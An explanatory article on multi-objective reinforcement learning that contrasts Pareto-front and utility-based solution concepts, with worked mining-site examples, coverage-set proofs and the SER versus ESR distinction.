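# Defining solutions in multi-objective reinforcement learning by user utility or by Pareto dominance

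## What counts as a solution when an agent has several objectives?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents on several goals at once. For example, a traffic signal should keep queues short and the crossing safe, and a wind turbine should produce a lot of power without wearing out its parts. Such goals conflict, so usually no single way of behaving is best for all of them, and researchers disagree about what the training should produce instead. Some take the Pareto front, a set from optimisation theory, as the answer. Others derive the answer from what they know about the person who will use the agent.

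### One reward, then several

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At every step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. In the traffic-signal example that Röpke (2026) uses throughout *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, the road network is the environment, changing the lights is an action, and shorter queues bring a higher reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is deterministic if it never randomises, and stationary if it depends only on the current state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward arriving $k$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. Most environments involve chance, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The value of a policy is its expected return.

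The formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. With a single reward, the value of a policy is one number, so one can compare any two policies and look for the best. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, restate the classic theorem that some optimal policy is both deterministic and stationary, so the search can be limited to policies of that kind.

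A multi-objective Markov decision process changes one ingredient. The reward function now returns a vector $\mathbf{r}$ with one number for each objective, and the value of a policy $\pi$ becomes a vector as well:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_1$ is the first reward vector of a run, $\mathbf{r}_2$ the second and so on, and the average is over runs in which the agent follows $\pi$.

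Unlike single numbers, value vectors order policies only partially. Röpke compares signal settings worth (−10, 9) and (−8, 7), where the first number is the delay in minutes per vehicle, negated so that higher is better, and the second is a safety score out of 10. The first setting is safer but slower, so the vectors alone don't rank the two. They do rank a setting worth (−12, 7) below the one worth (−8, 7), because it is slower and no safer. To rank the remaining pairs, somebody has to say how much safety a minute of delay is worth.

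### Why not add the objectives up?

Roijers and colleagues describe three kinds of situation in which combining an agent's objectives into a single reward is impossible, infeasible or undesirable. They are responding to the view that someone should combine the objectives at the start and then use ordinary methods. The reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, supports that view. It holds that maximising the expected sum of a single scalar reward captures all that people mean by goals and purposes.

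Suppose a transport authority wants short journeys and little pollution. It can express both in money, but the price of the pollution credits it has to buy changes all the time, and computing a new plan every day may take too long. It does better to compute, once, a set of policies that contains a best one for every price, and to pick from the set when it knows the day's price. Other objectives may never have a known price. A new train line may spoil a beautiful view, and planners, especially in a committee, may be unable to say what the view is worth but still able to choose between actual plans. The survey draws on decision analysis, where practitioners have long found that people struggle more with hypothetical trade-offs than with real alternatives. Even a user who can state a preference exactly may state one that is not a weighted sum. Converting the problem to a single objective can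 then destroy the property that rewards add up step by step, which standard algorithms depend on.

In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) also object that using a single reward leaves the trade-off to an engineer. In practice the engineer guesses at some bonuses and penalties, trains the agent, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. The engineer is then setting a trade-off on behalf of, say, the government that owns the reservoir, and sees only the policies those guesses produce. The paper cites two studies on engaging a wet clutch quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results, but a later one tried several utility functions and found better policies. This case shows that an acceptable policy can be some way short of the best available, but not that single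 rewards do badly in general, since a luckier choice of reward might have found the better policies too.

The upshot is that training should often return a set of policies. Which set is the matter in dispute.

### Four sites and two minerals

A small example will help here and later. It adapts a mining task from Roijers and colleagues. In each run a mining agent picks one of four sites and digs there, and the sites yield two minerals in these amounts (say, in tonnes):

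| Site | First mineral | Second mineral | Dominating site |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | none |
| Y | 0 | 10 | none |
| Z | 4 | 4 | none |
| W | 3 | 3 | Z |

Going to a given site is a deterministic policy. Its value vector is the site's yields, because the yields are fixed and a run consists of one decision.

One value vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one:

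$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff \forall i:\ V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \ \text{ and } \ \exists i:\ V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'}$$

Z dominates W because it yields 4 tonnes of each mineral and W yields 3. X yields 10 tonnes in total and W only 6, but X does not dominate W because W yields some of the second mineral and X yields none. Y does not dominate W either, because W yields some of the first mineral and Y yields none. Between X and Y, X and Z, or Y and Z, each site yields more of one mineral and less of the other, so only W is dominated. The Pareto front is the set of policies whose value vectors no other available policy dominates, which here means X, Y and Z.

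The front depends on which policies are available. This one is for an agent that must commit to one site. If the agent can choose between sites by tossing a coin, it has more policies available, and the front can change.

### Bringing in the user

Dominance can be checked without deciding what the minerals are worth, but it ranks only one of the six pairs. Ranking the others requires a utility function $u$, which turns a vector of outcomes into a single number for how good it is for the user. Much of the literature calls this a scalarisation function.

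The simplest kind of utility function is linear, a weighted sum $u(\mathbf{V}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}$ with positive weights that add up to 1. It suits an owner who sells both minerals on the open market, and the weights represent relative prices. At equal prices, X and Y are worth 5 each, Z is worth 4 and W is worth 3.

For an owner with regular customers for both minerals, the first tonne of each may keep buyers happy while the tenth adds little. The utility $u(\mathbf{V}) = \sqrt{V_1} + \sqrt{V_2}$ might describe this owner better than a weighted sum. It ranks Z first with 4, W second with about 3.5, and X and Y joint last with about 3.2. No choice of prices in a weighted sum would rank Z first.

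Both owners have a monotonically increasing utility function, meaning one that rises whenever one objective improves and no other gets worse. Roijers and colleagues regard this as a minimal demand and find it hard to think of a natural utility function that violates it. This property connects utility with dominance. Since Z dominates W, every increasing utility function ranks Z above W. The owner with regular customers prefers W to both X and Y, which are on the Pareto front, but doesn't need W because Z is available.

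One can now say precisely which policies are worth keeping. Take a class $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions that the user might have, and let $\Pi$ be the set of allowed policies. The undominated set contains all policies that are optimal for at least one function in the class:

$$U(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi : \exists u \in \mathcal{U}\ \ \forall \pi' \in \Pi:\ u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \ge u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'})\}$$

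A coverage set is a subset of the undominated set that contains an optimal policy for every utility function in the class. Suppose a fifth site yields (10, 0), the same as X. For the class of all increasing utility functions, the undominated set would contain both sites, but a coverage set needs only one of them. A problem therefore has one undominated set but may have several coverage sets, and an algorithm ideally finds the smallest.

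The undominated set depends on which utility functions $\mathcal{U}$ contains. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains all increasing functions, the undominated set is the Pareto front, and Hayes and colleagues define the front that way. A narrower class can give a smaller set. A slightly wider one can make the set larger without requiring more policies in practice. For example, the class of functions that never fall when an objective improves includes the utility of a user who doesn't care about minerals, which is always zero. Every policy is optimal for this user, including W, so W joins the undominated set. But W is no better than Z for this user, so a Pareto coverage set, which has one policy for each distinct value vector on the front, still serves every user.

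### Averaging first or judging first

So far the utility function has taken a value vector as its input, and a value vector is already an average over runs. That is a choice. Write $\mathbf{G}$ for the vector of returns from a single run, so that $\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]$ when the agent follows $\pi$. There are two ways to score the policy:

$$\text{SER: } u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$$

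Scalarised expected returns (SER) applies the utility function to the average outcome over many runs, while expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies it to the outcome of each run and then averages the results.

Hayes and colleagues explain the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, the commuter can sometimes be late as long as the journey is usually short enough, so SER is the right criterion. If the employer fines every late arrival, each day counts separately, so ESR is right. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the train takes 40 minutes every day, while the car takes 20 minutes on half the days and 60 on the other half, at the same cost and comfort. The utility is 1 for a journey of at most 45 minutes and 0 for a longer one. Both options average 40 minutes, so both score 1 under SER. Under ESR, the train scores 1 and the car 0.5. A commuter with the strict employer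 who relied on SER could therefore choose the car and be fined on half the days.

Medical treatment is an even clearer case for ESR. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, point out that a treatment plan for a serious illness runs once for a given patient, who lives with that one combination of recovery and side effects and isn't helped by a good average over other patients. They contrast this with a mining company, which supplies several resources to its customers and is concerned with the average amount of each.

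SER and ESR agree when the utility function is linear, because $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{G}] = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]$. They also agree for each of the four mining sites individually, whatever the utility function, because the sites' yields involve no chance. In other cases the choice matters. According to Hayes and colleagues, SER is the usual criterion in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and ESR is more usual in game theory.

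### Assuming the front or deriving a set

The terms researchers still use for the two approaches, axiomatic and utility-based, go back to the 2013 survey by Roijers and colleagues. They call an approach axiomatic if it "begins with the axiom that the optimal solution set is the Pareto front", and a footnote gives the example of another survey, *Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* by Liu, Xu and Hu (2015, though they cite it as 2013). Their own utility-based approach derives the solution set from what one can assume about the utility function, which kinds of policy the user allows, and whether the user needs one policy or several.

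In the 2015 workshop paper *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues argued that the solution concept should be derived from what researchers know about the user's utility function, "rather than axiomatically assumed to be the Pareto front".

The word "axiomatic" is unfortunate because in decision theory it suggests nearly the reverse. The axioms of expected utility theory are conditions on a person's preferences, such as completeness and transitivity, which together imply that the person chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. An axiomatic approach in that sense ends with a utility function. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the word means only that one assumes from the start that the Pareto front is the solution, without putting any conditions on anyone's preferences.

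The utility-based approach also starts from an assumption. Roijers and colleagues openly assume that somebody selects one policy before the agent acts, and that this selection amounts to collapsing each value vector into a single utility. On their account, this happens even if it takes place entirely in the user's head and the user cannot write the function down. If this premise holds, the user needs only a set that contains an optimal policy for every utility function they might have, so finding such a set solves the problem. Roijers and colleagues therefore claim only that their derivation finds the right set, and that it gives a reason for using the Pareto front when the front is that set.

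Some researchers do follow the axiomatic view, at least out of habit. *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, opens with a two-legged robot that has to trade speed against energy efficiency, says that a Pareto policy set exists where a single optimal policy does not, and leaves the final selection to the user's preferences. Many people would accept this approach, and it is right for some users, but a front built from value vectors already averages the returns. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé suspect that this is an important reason why most of the field works with SER, because researchers who take the front as given never have to ask how people will use the policies and so don't notice the choice between SER and ESR.

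The utility-based approach is now probably the more common of the two, at least by name. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the more prevalent one, and Vamplew, Foale and colleagues have proposed extending it to single-objective problems in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Its meaning has shifted a little. According to the 2025 paper, the approach needs a utility function that is known in advance and can be written in closed form. The 2013 survey's version requires much less, since the user's weights are unknown during training in two of its three situations, and in one of those they are never written down. Even knowing only that utility is increasing is the kind of knowledge the approach needs.

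That is also why the two approaches can agree. *MOMAland* (2024), a set of benchmarks for problems with several agents and several objectives, says the utility-based approach falls back on the axiomatic one when nothing more is known about the utility function. In the mining example, a researcher who takes the axiomatic approach gives the owner X, Y and Z to choose from. A utility-based researcher first asks whether the owner sells at market prices or has regular customers to keep, and whether the agent may pick a site at random. If the owner can't answer the first question and says no to the second, the utility-based researcher also offers X, Y and Z.

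## How can a solution set be derived from what is known about the user?

The utility-based approach works backwards from someone's choice of one policy for the agent to follow. It assumes that this person is maximising some utility function, even if only implicitly, so training can leave out any policy that no plausible utility function ranks first. The derivations below use SER, so they always apply the utility function to average outcomes.

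### From the user to an algorithm

Hayes and colleagues split the work into five steps:

1. Collect everything already known about the user's utility.
2. Decide which types of policy to allow.
3. Derive from these two answers what the solution should be.
4. Choose or design an algorithm that finds it.
5. If the solution is a set, design a way for the user to choose from it.

Steps 1 and 2 can run in parallel, but step 3 depends on the answers from both, and steps 4 and 5 depend on step 3. A researcher who takes the axiomatic approach skips the first three steps.

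In step 1, the researcher may learn, for example, that the user trades on an open market everything the objectives measure, so utility is linear. The researcher must also choose between SER and ESR at this stage.

Step 5 is easy when the set is small enough to show the user every value vector. For large sets, Hayes and colleagues point to a method by Zintgraf and others that asks the user which policies they prefer and fits a statistical model of the utility function to the answers. The method also assumes that utility rises with every objective, which is the same assumption that helps to shrink the set.

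### Does the user need one policy or several?

Hayes and colleagues distinguish six scenarios, three of which come from the 2013 survey. The scenarios differ mainly in when the user's utility function becomes known.

| Scenario | What happens to the utility function | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Known utility function | The user can state it before training | One policy |
| Interactive decision support | The agent learns it during training by asking the user | One policy |
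| Unknown utility function | It becomes explicit after training | A set |
| Decision support | It stays in the user's head, and the user picks a policy by inspection | A set |
| Dynamic utility function | It changes over time | A set |
| Review and adjust | The user is unsure of it and may revise the choice, or even the objectives | A set |

A traveller whose arrival time, mode of transport and budget are fixed needs only one plan. Another traveller may find it hard to say how much they value comfort but can rank a few proposed journeys while the agent is still learning. In this interactive scenario, one policy is enough if the rankings have made the traveller's preferences clear by the time training stops. Otherwise, the traveller would still need a set of policies.

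Whether the utility function becomes explicit later or stays in the user's head makes no difference to the training algorithm, since the solution set has to cover every possible function. A solution set is also useful when preferences change. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where a truck may take a week to build and a submarine more than ten years, while governments and their priorities change. One could train a single policy and adapt it after each change of government, but the agent would behave suboptimally while it adapted.

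In the review-and-adjust scenario, even the objectives can change. A city might train a traffic controller with pollution as one objective, then discover from a map that the pollution is worst around a school. Hayes and colleagues propose splitting the objective into overall pollution and pollution at sensitive places. Choosing another policy from the old set may not be enough, because a policy that keeps the air near the school clean but causes slightly more pollution overall could have looked dominated on the old objectives and been left out.

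### When utility is a weighted sum

Suppose the mining owner sells at market prices. Let $w$ be the relative price of the first mineral and $1-w$ that of the second. X is then worth $10w$, Y is worth $10(1-w)$, and Z is worth 4 whatever the prices. Since $w$ or $1-w$ is at least one half, the better of X and Y is always worth at least 5. Z is therefore never the best choice, and X and Y form a convex coverage set.

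The same reasoning works for tasks with many steps. With fixed weights, the utility of the average outcome equals the expected sum of the weighted rewards:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\right]$$

If the user's weights $\mathbf{w}$ are known, one can treat the weighted sum $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$ of the reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ as a single reward and solve an ordinary Markov decision process with a standard algorithm. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give the example of a self-driving car whose passenger has back pain and is in no hurry. The passenger puts weights of 0.1 on speed, 0.5 on saving money and 0.4 on comfort. Braking before a speed bump yields (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) on these objectives and accelerating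 yields (5, −0.2, −1). The weighted reward is 1 for braking and 0 for accelerating, so braking is better at this step.

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, so one such policy is enough if the owner knows the prices before training. If the owner does not know them, each possible set of prices still has a best policy of this kind. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many such policies, so a finite set covers infinitely many possible prices. Roijers and colleagues use this to prove that a convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies is enough even when the user would also accept randomised or non-stationary ones.

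The undominated set can still be infinite. At equal prices, an agent that picks X with any probability and Y otherwise brings in 5 on average, so each of these policies is optimal for one utility function in the class. The owner doesn't need the mixed policies, since X and Y are just as good at those prices.

### When all one knows is that more is better

Now suppose the researcher knows only that the owner's utility increases with each mineral and that the owner wants a deterministic policy. X and Y are no longer enough, because the owner with regular customers prefers Z to both. A Pareto coverage set is the smallest set that is always enough.

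To see that it is enough, take any increasing utility function $u$ and any policy $\pi'$ that is not on the front. Some policy dominates $\pi'$. If that policy is not on the front either, another dominates it, and so on. With finitely many value vectors this chain has to stop, because dominance never leads back to an earlier vector, and it stops at a policy $\pi$ on the front. Dominance carries over along the chain, so

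$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) > u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}).$$

Therefore, no policy off the front is best for any increasing utility function. If the function can stay flat but never falls when an objective improves, a policy off the front is still no better than the one on the front that dominates it. Policies with the same value vector have the same utility under SER, so keeping one policy per value vector is enough.

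If there are infinitely many value vectors, the chain might go on for ever, with each policy a little better than the last and none best. This can't happen when the set of achievable vectors contains its own boundary. It does, for example, with randomised stationary policies in a finite problem, since their value vectors form a convex polytope, as *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) notes. (A convex polytope is a solid with flat faces and no dents, or with two objectives a polygon.)

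Showing that nothing smaller will do means finding, for each value vector on the front, a user who would lose if it were missing. The Tchebycheff function supplies such users. It measures how far a value vector falls short of an ideal point $\mathbf{p}$ that is at least as good as any policy on every objective:

$$\psi(\mathbf{V}) = -\max_i\, w_i\,(p_i - V_i) \;-\; \epsilon \sum_i w_i\,(p_i - V_i)$$

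The first term is the worst weighted shortfall on any objective. The second, with a tiny positive $\epsilon$, makes the function increasing, so that an improvement on any objective raises the score. With $\mathbf{p} = (10, 10)$, equal weights of 0.5 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, Z scores −3.06, W scores −3.57, and X and Y both score −5.05. So Z is the single best choice for a user with this function.

One can do the same for any value vector $\mathbf{V}^*$ on the front by placing $\mathbf{p}$ strictly above every achievable value and making each weight proportional to $1/(p_i - V^*_i)$. $\mathbf{V}^*$ then has the same weighted shortfall on every objective. Any other value vector is lower than $\mathbf{V}^*$ on at least one objective, or it would dominate $\mathbf{V}^*$. Its weighted shortfall on that objective is greater than that of $\mathbf{V}^*$, and so its worst weighted shortfall is greater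 too. With finitely many value vectors, one can choose $\epsilon$ small enough that the second term never changes which vector is chosen. Roijers and colleagues take this result from Perny and Weng and conclude that, if one knows only that utility is increasing, one can't discard any part of the front except duplicates.

Real users may not have such a utility function. Some may care most about the worst shortfall, but the proof uses weights tailored to each policy. A researcher who knows enough about the user to rule out some of these functions can drop the policies that are optimal only under those functions.

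### When the agent can change its mind from day to day

So far the mining agent has chosen a site once. Suppose it now chooses every day, for ever, with a discount factor $\gamma$. There is only one state, so a policy that is both deterministic and stationary goes to the same site every day. Among such policies, always choosing Z is still on the front. But the agent could also alternate between X and Y, starting with X, which is a deterministic policy too, though not a stationary one. The two value vectors are

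$$\text{alternating: } \left(\frac{10}{1-\gamma^2},\ \frac{10\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\right) \qquad \text{always Z: } \left(\frac{4}{1-\gamma},\ \frac{4}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Multiplying the discounted returns by $1-\gamma$ makes them easier to compare. Z then gives 4 of each mineral. Alternating gives $10/(1+\gamma)$ of the first, which is always more than 5, and $10\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ of the second, which is more than 4 when $\gamma$ is above 2/3. Alternating therefore dominates Z when $\gamma$ is above 2/3. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the unscaled returns are about (52.6, 47.4) for alternating and (40, 40) for Z.

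Roijers and colleagues use a similar example, adapted from a 1982 paper by White, with yields of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). In their version, alternating beats Z once $\gamma$ is above 1/2. The thresholds apply only to alternation, and a less patient owner may do better with another schedule. In the example above, with $\gamma = 0.6$, going to X on the first day and to Y ever after yields (10, 15), against (10, 10) for Z. Z is safe from every schedule only when $\gamma$ is below 0.4. The first day then carries more than 60 per cent of the total weight, so the agent can't make up later for a mineral it neglects on that day.

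A Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies therefore has to include non-stationary ones, which complicates the search. Standard algorithms use a value function to choose the best action in each state. In the mining problem, the best site also depends on the day, so the value function would have to as well. This is normal when a run has a fixed number of steps, but Roijers and colleagues point out that it isn't possible when the run never ends.

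Knowing the utility function exactly doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the owner with regular customers, whose utility is $\sqrt{V_1} + \sqrt{V_2}$, plans for two days without discounting. Two days at Z yield (8, 8), with a utility of about 5.7, while a day at X and a day at Y yield (10, 10), with a utility of about 6.3. If an engineer instead gives the agent each day's utility as its reward, the rewards total 4 + 4 = 8 for two days at Z and about 3.2 + 3.2 = 6.4 for the other plan, so the agent learns to choose Z. This happens because the utility function is nonlinear, so adding up the daily utilities doesn't give the utility of the two-day total.

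Sometimes the best action depends on what the agent has collected rather than on the time step. In an example by Roijers and colleagues, the utility is the smaller of two objectives, and the agent reaches a state having earned either (5, 0) or (3, 3). It can now earn (4, 4) or (0, 5). If the two histories are equally likely, an agent that takes (0, 5) after (5, 0) and (4, 4) after (3, 3) averages (6, 6), for a utility of 6. Always taking (4, 4) averages (8, 5.5), for a utility of 5.5, and always taking (0, 5) gives a utility of 4.

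Deschamps and colleagues give the practical example of a delivery company that serves two large clients, loses the partnership if it neglects either, and measures success by the smaller of the two delivery counts. A truck that always makes the same choice serves only one client and scores 0, but one that keeps track of past deliveries can serve both without choosing at random.

### When the agent may toss a coin

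In the single choice of site, the agent could also randomise. A mixture policy picks one of several base policies at random at the start of each run. If the agent picks X with probability $q$ and Y otherwise, its value vector is $(10q,\ 10(1-q))$. This vector dominates Z for any $q$ from 0.4 to 0.6. For example, $q = 0.5$ gives (5, 5). The owner with regular customers should also drop Z, because (5, 5) is worth about 4.5 to them and (4, 4) only 4. This argument assumes that the owner cares about averages over runs. It fails for users who care about the outcome of a single run, because no single run yields (5, 5).

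If the user allows mixtures, a convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies is enough for every increasing utility function, linear or not. Mixtures of neighbouring policies in this set fill in the straight lines between their value vectors (or flat faces, with more than two objectives), and no policy can do better. For any weights, some deterministic stationary policy is best, and the convex coverage set contains one. A policy beyond these lines would have a higher weighted value than every policy in the set for some choice of weights, so no such policy exists. In the mining example, no policy can be worth (5, 6), because it would earn 5.5 at equal prices, where X and Y earn 5 and no other policy earns more.

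A mixture should combine only neighbouring solutions. If another site yielded (7, 7), tossing a coin between X and Y would still give (5, 5) on average, which is worse than going to the new site. The agent would have to mix the new site with either X or Y.

The geometry is the same when the agent randomises at every step. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013) describes randomised stationary policies as the points of a polytope whose corners are deterministic policies. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) states that for stochastic policies, the Pareto front equals the convex hull, which is the undominated set for linear utility. In the daily mining problem with $\gamma = 0.9$, tossing a coin every morning averages (50, 50), as does a single toss at the start. But the right probabilities are easier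 to find for a single toss, because the average is then a simple weighted sum. Deschamps and colleagues cite a finding by Lu and others that in practice nobody can find the probabilities that give a stochastic policy a chosen value vector.

Roijers and colleagues call it surprising that a Pareto coverage set is necessary in only one of the settings they consider, because most researchers use Pareto optimality as their solution concept. In that setting, the user needs several policies, may have a nonlinear utility function and accepts only deterministic behaviour. The table gives the solution for every setting, with the answer for the one-off choice of site in brackets.

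| Utility function | Allowed policies | If one policy is enough | If the user needs a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Any | One deterministic stationary policy (X or Y, depending on prices) | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies (X and Y) |
| Increasing | Deterministic only | One deterministic policy, possibly non-stationary (Z for the owner with regular customers) | Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies, including non-stationary ones (X, Y and Z) |
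| Increasing | Randomised as well | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies (a fair coin between X and Y for the same owner) | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies, as a base for mixtures (X and Y) |

How often a Pareto coverage set is needed depends on how often people object to randomising. Roijers and colleagues see no reason to exclude stochastic policies in advance in most applications, but they think that tossing a coin over a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, and Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object. Randomising can also be useful in itself. Deschamps and colleagues suggest that a fleet of self-driving cars could choose routes partly at random so that they don't all converge on the same road.

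Hayes and colleagues also give the example of a dam whose controller has some chance of opening the gates and flooding a town. This argument against randomising is weaker than it looks, because a deterministic policy could carry the same chance of a flood due to the weather, and the town would object just as much. The town objects to using an average that hides the possible disaster.

### Is the Pareto front too large?

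Hayes and colleagues object to the axiomatic approach partly because the Pareto front is "typically too large". They support this by saying that a much smaller set is enough if the user allows mixtures. That is true, but it doesn't show how large Pareto fronts typically are.

In small problems, the Pareto and convex coverage sets differ little in size. The mining example has three policies in the first and two in the second. *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* (Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, 2015) gives an example with the same set sizes, in which three agents with two actions each share a payoff on two objectives. Three of the eight joint actions have total payoffs on the Pareto front, at (7, 2), (5, 4) and (4, 7). A convex coverage set needs only the first and last, since an equal mixture of them averages (5.5, 4.5), which dominates (5, 4).

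At the other extreme, Perny and colleagues describe a deterministic problem with $N+1$ states in which the deterministic stationary policies produce $2^N$ different value vectors, all of them Pareto-optimal. In effect, the agent decides $N$ times which of two objectives receives the next reward, with rewards of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The first objective can receive any total from 0 to $2^N - 1$, and the second gets the rest. With $N = 20$, a Pareto coverage set of these policies has 1,048,576 members. A convex coverage set has only two, because all the value vectors lie on one straight line and a weighted sum is always highest at one of its ends (or equally high everywhere).

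That problem is a worst case, in which every gain on one objective is an equal loss on the other. A rough calculation gives a much smaller front when the objectives are unrelated. Suppose the value vectors of $n$ policies are independent random draws on two independent objectives, and rank the policies from best to worst on the first. The $k$-th policy is on the front only if it beats all the policies before it on the second objective, which happens with probability $1/k$. The expected size of the front is therefore $1 + 1/2 + \cdots + 1/n$, or about 14 for a million policies. Real objectives usually conflict to some degree, and more objectives make the front larger, so with a million policies most problems probably have fronts of between 14 and a million. "Typically" is therefore too strong. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* makes the safer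 claim that the front "can become prohibitively large".

Run times give indirect evidence of how much smaller the convex coverage set is than the Pareto front. *Multi-Objective Variable Elimination for Collaborative Graphical Games* (Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, 2013) compared two versions of an algorithm for teams of agents that choose their actions once, one computing the convex coverage set and the other the Pareto front. The convex version needs linear programming to decide which vectors to keep, which takes more work than the pairwise comparisons in the Pareto version, so it should be faster only where it keeps considerably fewer vectors. On random problems with five objectives, it became faster than the Pareto version at 20 agents. On a benchmark in which groups of workers choose between gold and silver mines, run time seemed to grow linearly with the number of agents for the convex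 version and quadratically for the Pareto version. The convex version took less than ten seconds for 100 agents. Computing the convex set therefore saves time in large, structured problems, but it is doubtful that it does in small ones.

The front is hard to compute exactly for reasons beyond its size. Perny and colleagues cite proofs that even deciding whether some deterministic policy dominates a given value vector is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

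A defender of the axiomatic approach can argue that an approximate front is enough. Perny and colleagues use an approximation that contains, for every policy on the front, a policy within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of it on each objective. For positive values up to $K$ on $n$ objectives, this takes at most $\lceil \log K / \log(1+\epsilon) \rceil^n$ policies. In the problem with a million value vectors, excluding the two that contain a zero, a tolerance of 10 per cent gives a bound of $146^2$, or about 21,000. The only assumption about the user is that differences of 10 per cent don't matter. But 21,000 policies are still far too many for a person to inspect.

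Knowing a little more about the user can give a better solution set. Perny and colleagues assume that the user prefers a fairer distribution, so moving reward from a better-served objective to a worse-served one is an improvement if the sum stays the same and the amount moved is less than the gap between them. Such a user prefers (10, 10) to (14, 6). This assumption and the assumption that more is better together define Lorenz dominance. In the problem with a million value vectors, Lorenz dominance leaves only the two that split the total as evenly as whole numbers allow. Neither is in the convex coverage set, which holds the two most lopsided vectors. A researcher who assumed linear utility to save effort would have given this user only the two worst policies for them.

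The assumption doesn't always reduce the number of solutions so much. Perny and colleagues give another problem in which the number of fair solutions is also exponential. In the mining example, X, Y and Z all remain undominated, because Z is fairer but yields less in total. But a fair-minded owner is indifferent between X and Y, so a coverage set needs only Z and one of those two. If the owner also cares about averages and accepts a coin toss between X and Y, the average result is (5, 5). This is at least as fair as any other option and yields as much in total as X or Y, so the researcher can hand over a single policy.

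## When does the Pareto front leave out an outcome that matters?

The best argument for computing the Pareto front by default is that it contains an optimal policy for every increasing utility function, provided that the function is applied to average outcomes and one agent acts for one user. Under those conditions, a researcher doesn't need to know the user's utility function, though the front may include more policies than anyone needs. Röpke notes that people often assume axiomatically that the guarantee holds for any decision-maker. But if a user's utility depends on the outcome of a single run, the front can leave out the only policy that is any good for them. When several agents act for different users, the front can also leave out every outcome on which those agents would settle, though it is less clear that this counts against the front.

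### A user who lives with a single run

Suppose the mining owner makes an alloy from equal parts of the two minerals and gets next to nothing for any surplus. This utility function fits:

$$u(v_1, v_2) = \min(v_1, v_2) + 0.01\,(v_1 + v_2)$$

The first term is the number of tonnes the owner can match up. The second is the small income from selling minerals, and it makes the function increasing.

| Option | Average yield | Utility of the average (SER) | Average utility (ESR) |
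|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin between X and Y | (5, 5) | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| Z | (4, 4) | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| X or Y alone | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the agent digs hundreds of times and the owner can store the minerals, the amount of alloy depends on the average yields, so the coin toss between X and Y is best. But if the agent digs only once, the coin toss yields 10 tonnes of one mineral and none of the other, and Z has about 40 times the average utility. Z is still not on the Pareto front once mixtures are allowed, because the coin toss's average yield of (5, 5) dominates Z's (4, 4). The front then contains only X, Y and their mixtures, which all have an average utility of 0.1 for a single dig.

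If a utility-based derivation assumes SER, it fails in the same way, because it produces X and Y, and this owner would get 0.1 from either. The utility-based approach helps here only because its first step includes choosing between SER and ESR.

The proof that the front is enough assumes that a policy's score depends only on its value vector. This is true under SER, but under ESR the score also depends on how the outcomes spread around that vector. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (Hayes, 2022) concludes that expected value vectors are not sufficient to determine optimality under ESR. The owner's utility function is concave, so averaging the outcomes before applying it can overstate the expected utility but never understate it. Here it overstates the coin toss's utility by 5 and Z's by nothing, which reverses their order.

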